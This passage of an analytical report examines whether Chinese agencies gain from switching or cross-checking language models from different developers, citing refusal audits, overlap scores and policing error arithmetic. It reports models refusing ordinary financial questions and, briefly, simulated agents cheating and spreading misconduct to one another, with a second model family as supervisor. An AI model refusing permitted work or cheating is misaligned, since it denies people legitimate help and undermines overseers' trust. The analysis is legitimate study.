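| Model | Countries' policies on Taiwan (English) | Ten most sensitive topics (English) | Ten most sensitive topics (Mandarin) | All questions about Taiwan itself (English) |
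|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 86% | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 42% | 8% | 62% | 50% |

Every model had trouble with Taiwan, even in questions about food and geography. By the same reasoning as for the 72 requests, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen must have at least 30 failures in common among the 40 questions about Taiwan itself, and all four models must have at least ten in common.

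The models diverged on other topics. Kimi failed 69% of the time when asked how other countries treat political opposition, while DeepSeek failed 19% of the time. Qwen had the highest failure rate on Taiwan but one of the lowest on the ten most sensitive topics overall. These results are evidence against a single nested order, in which the strictest model on one subject would be the strictest on all.

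The best choice of backup also depended on the language. On the ten most sensitive topics, Kimi and GLM both failed on at most 8% of questions in English, because GLM failed on only 8%. In Mandarin, they both failed on at least 45%, while Kimi and Qwen both failed on at most about 14%. An office that chose GLM based on the English results would have had a much worse backup in Mandarin than it expected.

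These figures are approximate because another AI model, Claude, scored the answers, and each model answered each question only once per language. CEIAS also accessed the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose providers may alter the models or add instructions.

### Refusals in ordinary work

Political filters can also block work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Three versions of DeepSeek refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The questions were about topics such as revenue. Switching between these versions would not have avoided the refusals.

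Kimi K2.6 refused eight questions about the same company. Kimi and GLM-5 both refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. The developers' filters seem to react to some of the same references, even in harmless documents. But Kimi also refused six questions about Nintendo for no apparent reason, and DeepSeek answered all six.

Such refusals were rare, occurring in 18 of 23,736 attempts by Chinese models in the main results. That total excludes Kimi's refusals because they occurred only on the developer's own service. Kimi answered the same requests when they were sent through another provider. An auditor therefore has to test the exact service that an organisation will use, because services offering the same model can have different filters.

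### A common core with different edges

The evidence is consistent with Chinese models sharing a core set of forbidden subjects. Models from different companies failed on June 1989, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan's status and political organising in China. Beyond these subjects, companies differ widely in how often their models refuse and which related subjects the models avoid.

Two simpler explanations fit the results less well. Baidu-Chat and Doubao could not have blocked such different numbers of questions if every company used the same list, and four services would be unlikely to have blocked the same two questions every time if the lists were wholly unrelated.

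The size of the core is much less certain than its existence. Researchers chose sensitive questions, so the core takes up a far larger share of their tests than it would of typical office work. The ranking of companies also varies between studies. Baidu-Chat blocked the most questions in Ablove and colleagues' test, but *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen tended to refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, while another Baidu chatbot, Wenxiaoyan, showed no clear tendency to do so.

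The newest models have not clearly stopped refusing the core topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The gap for Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points, and its provider blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could respond.

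*Model Audit* compares how models describe different countries' leaders and institutions. In its tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so a high refusal rate is not by itself evidence that a model is following Chinese rules. The two models might still have refused quite different prompts.

### Measuring overlap question by question

To find out how far two models' refusals overlap, an auditor has to put the same questions to both and count those that both refuse. The auditor then has to allow for how often each model refuses. If the models refuse a and b of N questions, independence predicts ab/N shared refusals, just as it does for failed tests, and the most they can share is the smaller of a and b. The number of shared refusals, O, can then be placed on a scale between the two:

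overlap = (O − ab/N) / (smaller of a and b − ab/N)

A score of 0 means that the models share as many refusals as independent models would, and 1 means that one model refuses everything the other does. If one model refuses 40 of 100 questions and another refuses 10, they would share four refusals on average if they were independent. If they share seven, the score is 0.5, and if they share all ten, it is 1. A negative score means that they share fewer refusals than independent models would, which would make them better backups for each other.

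Researchers have published how often models' safety refusals overlap, but without this adjustment. In *FalseReject* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. The two percentages differ only because Claude refused about 13% fewer prompts than GPT-4.5. Whether the overlap is larger than chance depends on what share of all prompts each model refused. If both refused about 70%, the overlap would be close to what we would expect from models that refuse independently.

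As with questions of mixed difficulty, a mix of subjects can distort even the adjusted score. Suppose the two models in the earlier example share four refusals, for a score of 0. If the auditor adds 900 recipe questions that both models answer, the number of shared refusals expected under independence falls to 0.4, and the score rises to 0.375 even though the models have not changed. An auditor should therefore report a separate score for each subject, along with the raw number of shared refusals.

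The auditor should also ask each question several times. If a model refuses a question on some attempts and answers it on others, even two copies of that model will seem to disagree. Comparing the model with itself shows how much disagreement is due to chance. The auditor should also count evasive and false answers as failures, along with refusals.

The data from Pan and Xu and from Ablove and colleagues are public, so other researchers could calculate, without running new tests, how much those models' refusals overlap question by question. To do the same for the models Chinese companies sell now, they would need either the individual answers from the 2026 audits or a new test in Chinese on the companies' own services.

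## What switching between model families would give a regime

No study has measured how often two models fail on the same cases in a working police force, prosecutor's office or censorship department. Any estimate for these institutions must be inferred from tests run elsewhere and from what agencies have published about their own systems.

### What Chinese agencies have installed

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses procurement documents, police announcements and state media to trace the use of AI in Chinese criminal justice. A county police bureau in Gansu said that its DeepSeek-based platform analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlyTek's language model, Spark. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek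 to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments and to build predictive models from them. Baidu sells a censorship service that runs on its Ernie models.

Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes most police applications of DeepSeek as pilots and says officers mainly use it for drafting documents and other basic tasks. But its source for the drafting claim is a 2024 book, and most of the police announcements date from 2025.

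Even less is known about which models work together. In 2023, Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. They added another model, not named in public accounts, in 2024 and DeepSeek in March 2025. It is unclear whether these models check one another, do different jobs, or whether the later ones replaced the earlier ones. 王昊月 (2025), an analyst at the consultancy CCID, counted more than 56 vendors that had supplied models for government work, so Chinese agencies could in principle use models from many vendors.

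The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) tell counties to use, in principle, the same models and computing resources as the government above them, to avoid "fragmentation". A province that follows this advice could have one model's faults in every county. The guidelines also list cross-checking between several models, along with human review, as a way to catch fabricated answers. A province could keep its counties uniform and still cross-check by running the same set of models everywhere, but the guidelines neither name any models nor explain how to choose ones that fail differently.

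### Ten thousand wrong judgements

Suppose a government uses a model to decide which of a million people the police should question, and the model misjudges 10,000 of them. The government then replaces it with another company's model, which also misjudges 10,000. The table shows how many people both models misjudge. The 42% in the middle column comes from the earlier worked example of easy and hard inputs, not from measurements of real models.

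| | Independent failures | Second model fails on 42% of the first's failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged by both models | 100 | 4,200 | 10,000 |
| Misjudged only by the old model | 9,900 | 5,800 | 0 |
| Misjudged only by the new model | 9,900 | 5,800 | 0 |
| Total misjudged after the switch | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the middle case, the switch corrects 5,800 wrong judgements and introduces 5,800 new ones about other people. That matters to someone the old model would have misjudged every year, but the total number of errors falls only if the new model is more accurate. The switch may also correct fewer errors than the table suggests, because police files would now record that officers questioned the people the old model flagged. A new model that reads those files could flag people it would otherwise have cleared.

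Running both models at once can reduce the total number of errors, depending on what officials do when the models disagree. Suppose each model wrongly flags 9,000 people and wrongly clears 1,000, and that 42% of each kind of error overlaps.

| Rule | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly cleared | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flag only if both models do | 3,780 | 1,580 | 5,360 |
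| Flag if either model does | 14,220 | 420 | 14,640 |

A government that worries more about missing an opponent than about questioning innocent people would flag anyone either model flags. With the second model, it would wrongly flag over 50% more people than with the first alone.

Alternatively, officials could decide the cases of the 11,600 people on whom the models disagree. At half an hour each, this would take 5,800 hours, or roughly three officials working full-time for a year. If the officials always decided correctly, 4,200 errors would remain. If they were right 80% of the time, 6,520 would remain. If they always sided with the first model, there would still be 10,000.

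The 4,200 shared errors are much harder to find because they are among 988,400 cases on which the models agree. A random check of 1,000 of those cases would turn up about four.

All of this assumes that someone can eventually find out who was misjudged. Ryan and colleagues cite figures from the national prosecution service showing that Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so acquittals would seldom reveal the errors. An agency that treated convictions as proof of accuracy would conclude that almost any model was right, and that any two models were both right.

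### How the answer changes with the kind of failure

The table gives an assessment for a government that uses models from different Chinese developers.

| Kind of failure | Switching | Standby | Voting or cross-checking | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Helps after a delay | Helps most | Helps if the remaining models can do the work | Plausible reasoning, no measurements |
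| Ordinary mistake | Mostly changes who is misjudged | Helps if someone notices the mistake | Helps, but less than independence predicts | Many experiments, none in policing |
| Shared blind spot | Little help | Little help | Little help, and can make officials overconfident | Strong in tests, indirect for state use |
| Required refusal | Little help on core subjects | Little help on core subjects | Little help on core subjects | Direct audits of public models |
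| Misconduct | Helps only after detection | Helps only after detection | Unreliable if agents influence one another | Few tests, all simulated |

**Outages and withdrawal.** A standby from another vendor is useful only if it can run when the first model cannot. The guidelines encourage provinces to pool their models and computing on shared platforms, and if such a platform failed, every model on it could stop. Models from different developers may also need the same chips. Chinese military researchers value DeepSeek partly because it runs on Huawei's processors, and in 2025 a state telecoms company sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model to Huawei servers. Withdrawal is less of a threat when an agency has downloaded a model's weights, because the vendor cannot easily take them back.

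Cross-checking has its best experimental support against **ordinary mistakes**. Votes among AI-written programs from different models captured 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With the least correlated pair of models, Nogueira and colleagues found that votes of three programs captured 59% and votes of five captured 69%. An agency could therefore do better by measuring joint failures before buying than by simply choosing two vendors.

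Two models can also be safer than three if doing nothing is safe. Bishop compares a majority vote of three systems with a pair that takes a safe action whenever its members disagree. If each system independently has a 90% chance of being free of faults, the risk that faults defeat the arrangement is 2.8% for the vote and 1% for the pair. For an arrest, the safe action might be to leave the person alone, but the calculation would not apply if the regime didn't regard that as safe.

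**Shared blind spots.** Minority languages are probably the clearest example in Chinese state use. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor what people write in them. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to give any developer much commercial reason to improve how its models handle their languages. So replacing one commercial model with another would probably leave the same messages misunderstood. The weakness may not be uniform. The same researchers describe a DeepSeek government service in the border city of Khorgos that can reportedly answer in Uyghur and Kazakh.

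The state is paying for specialised models instead. One national laboratory in Beijing is developing them for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has organised six regional universities to share language data. If several teams train on that data, their models could have the same gaps.

An agency's own records can also give models from different vendors the same blind spot. Shanghai's 206 System, which iFlyTek built for police, prosecutors and courts, learned from past cases. It helps officials decide whom to detain before trial, using more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. If past officials treated unemployed suspects too harshly, a second vendor's model trained on the same files could reproduce the bias. The earlier experiments with credit and census records showed this effect in simple models, but nobody has tested it on Chinese case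 files.

**Required refusals.** Chinese models refuse many of the same political requests, so an agency might gain more by changing how it runs a model than by switching to another. Ryan and colleagues asked models about 200 politically sensitive images. GLM showed signs of blocking when accessed through its developer, Z.ai, but not through an American host. Qwen showed signs of blocking in both English and Chinese through Alibaba, but only in Chinese through another American host. Both models still left out sensitive content when they answered through the American hosts. Running the weights on police servers could therefore remove the company's outer filter, but the model would still leave out what it has learned to omit.

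The exemption for non-public systems may also help officials less than it appears to. For general tasks such as drafting documents, the Cyberspace Administration of China tells government departments to use only publicly filed models, which are trained to refuse some requests. It allows specially trained models for more complex work, including law enforcement. A police force might therefore use an unrestricted model for investigations but a restricted one to write them up.

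**Misconduct** matters more as governments give AI systems tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report from a state research institute and Peking University, describes government agents as moving from trials to large-scale use. In the simulated tests, models differed in where they misbehaved, which supports using a second family as a supervisor. But cheating also spread between agents and could pass to a replacement that inherits the old agent's files. Nobody has published a comparable test inside a government agency, so any claim that a second family would prevent misconduct there is speculative.

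### How much partial diversity is worth

A second model family can be useful even if it doesn't fail independently of the first. Voting made the AI-written missile programs more reliable on average even though they shared many failures. In the million-person example, two models with heavily overlapping errors still disagree about 11,600 people, so reviewers know where to look. Chinese models also differ considerably outside the core forbidden subjects. A tax office or a permit desk could catch many routine mistakes by comparing the answers of two families.

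The case against is that cross-checking removes the errors that only one model makes but leaves those that both make, which tend to fall on the hardest cases. For a coercive apparatus, the hardest cases are likely to include coded political speech, minority languages and the early stages of a protest. Models often have little good training text on these subjects, and Chinese rules restrict what public models can output about several of them. An average improvement on ordinary questions would therefore overstate how well cross-checking protects against errors in political policing.

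Both arguments can be right about different offices. The evidence supports a moderate benefit in routine administration and a much smaller one in political work, unless the second model was developed outside the shared rules. Even in routine work, an agency should compare the pair with the best single model, because no combination in the contest-problem experiment beat it.

### Foreign models

An American model would differ most on required refusals, since the American models that Pan and Xu tested rarely refused political questions. The difference on ordinary mistakes would probably be smaller, because models from different countries are trained on much of the same text. If the American allegations about distillation are correct, Qwen may also have been trained partly on Claude's outputs, which would make Claude a less independent check for an agency using Qwen.

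Switching to a foreign model would have serious political drawbacks. Sending police files to an American company would expose whom the state watches, and the company or its government could end the service. The Chinese guidelines forbid officials from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. A foreign model would also describe the 1989 crackdown or Taiwan's status in ways that Chinese officials are not supposed to repeat. The agency could filter out these answers, but the filter would bring back some of the refusals the agency switched models to avoid.

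An office that buys access to a foreign model through a reseller may also be given a different model. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Chinese resellers offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, and that China's Ministry of State Security has warned users about weak encryption, retained data and sellers who substitute a different model. An office that bought "Claude" this way to check a Chinese model might unknowingly be checking it with another Chinese model.

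If the agency downloaded an American open model, it would avoid the reseller and keep the files at home. But it would have to maintain the model without the developer's help, and the best open models are mostly Chinese.

### Checks that do not use a language model

Safety engineers often get more diversity from a different kind of protection than from a second version of the same one. Bishop's example is a nuclear plant, where shutdown rods, boron in the water and a concrete containment work in different ways. A government's equivalents might be a database query that confirms a person's identity, or a fixed formula that checks whether a proposed criminal sentence is within the legal range. A district court in Shandong, China, adopted software to standardise sentences in 2006.

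Such checks have no learned refusals and cannot misread slang, because they do not process free text. That also limits them to questions with a definite answer. They can establish whether a suspect's car was on a certain street, but not whether a poem is a call to protest.

Other checks can also share bad inputs with the language model. If a camera system attaches the wrong name to a face, the database query and the model may both correctly process a false record. The integrated platforms that Chinese cities are building make this more likely, because many checks draw on the same pool of data.

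### Human reviewers

Language models probably have more in common with one another than with people in how they come to make mistakes. Chinese censorship companies still hire people to work alongside software that struggles with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what is forbidden. Ryan and colleagues found 2025 job advertisements seeking reviewers with political judgement and, in some cases, knowledge of Uyghur or Tibetan.

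The difference may shrink over time. According to the same advertisements, reviewers are expected to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct it. This should make the software more accurate, but the software can also learn the reviewers' misconceptions. Most of the jobs require only a degree and basic computer skills and typically pay 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, which is hardly enough to attract experts who would question the rules.

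Human review also fails if reviewers are not free to disagree. In Xinjiang, early versions of the police platform IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but officers had orders to follow it without question. Shanghai's system puts milder pressure on prosecutors. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain the decision and complete an approval form for a superior, while agreeing takes no extra work. A prosecutor's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the recommendation was right, and a second model would add little if the prosecutor had to defer to it too.

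A regime therefore has to give up some control to get a useful human check. An official who can overrule a wrongful flag can also protect a friend, take a bribe or refuse to act against protesters. If leaders adopted AI partly to depend less on officials, they would have to restore some of the discretion they wanted to remove. This trade-off follows from what an independent reviewer does, but no source measures how leaders weigh these risks.

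### Governments that import their models

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and Stanford HAI describes Chinese open models as "unavoidable" in global competition. An importing government without its own developers could run Qwen alongside an American or European model without breaking rules like China's. It would get more diversity on Chinese political subjects than a Chinese agency could get from two domestic models.

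Those subjects may matter little to the importing government. Neither model would have learned to refuse questions about that country's own opposition, unless they resembled something its developer restricts. If the government wanted such refusals, it would have to add them, and putting the same filter on both models would create a new shared failure. Both models might also handle the national language badly, for the same commercial reason that Chinese developers neglect Uyghur.

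If a regime imports models as a hosted service, a foreign company or government can also withdraw access, and the regime could lose two suppliers from the same country at once. Downloading the weights removes most of that risk, but the regime would still depend on foreign developers for improvements and might lack the specialists to find a fault that both models share.
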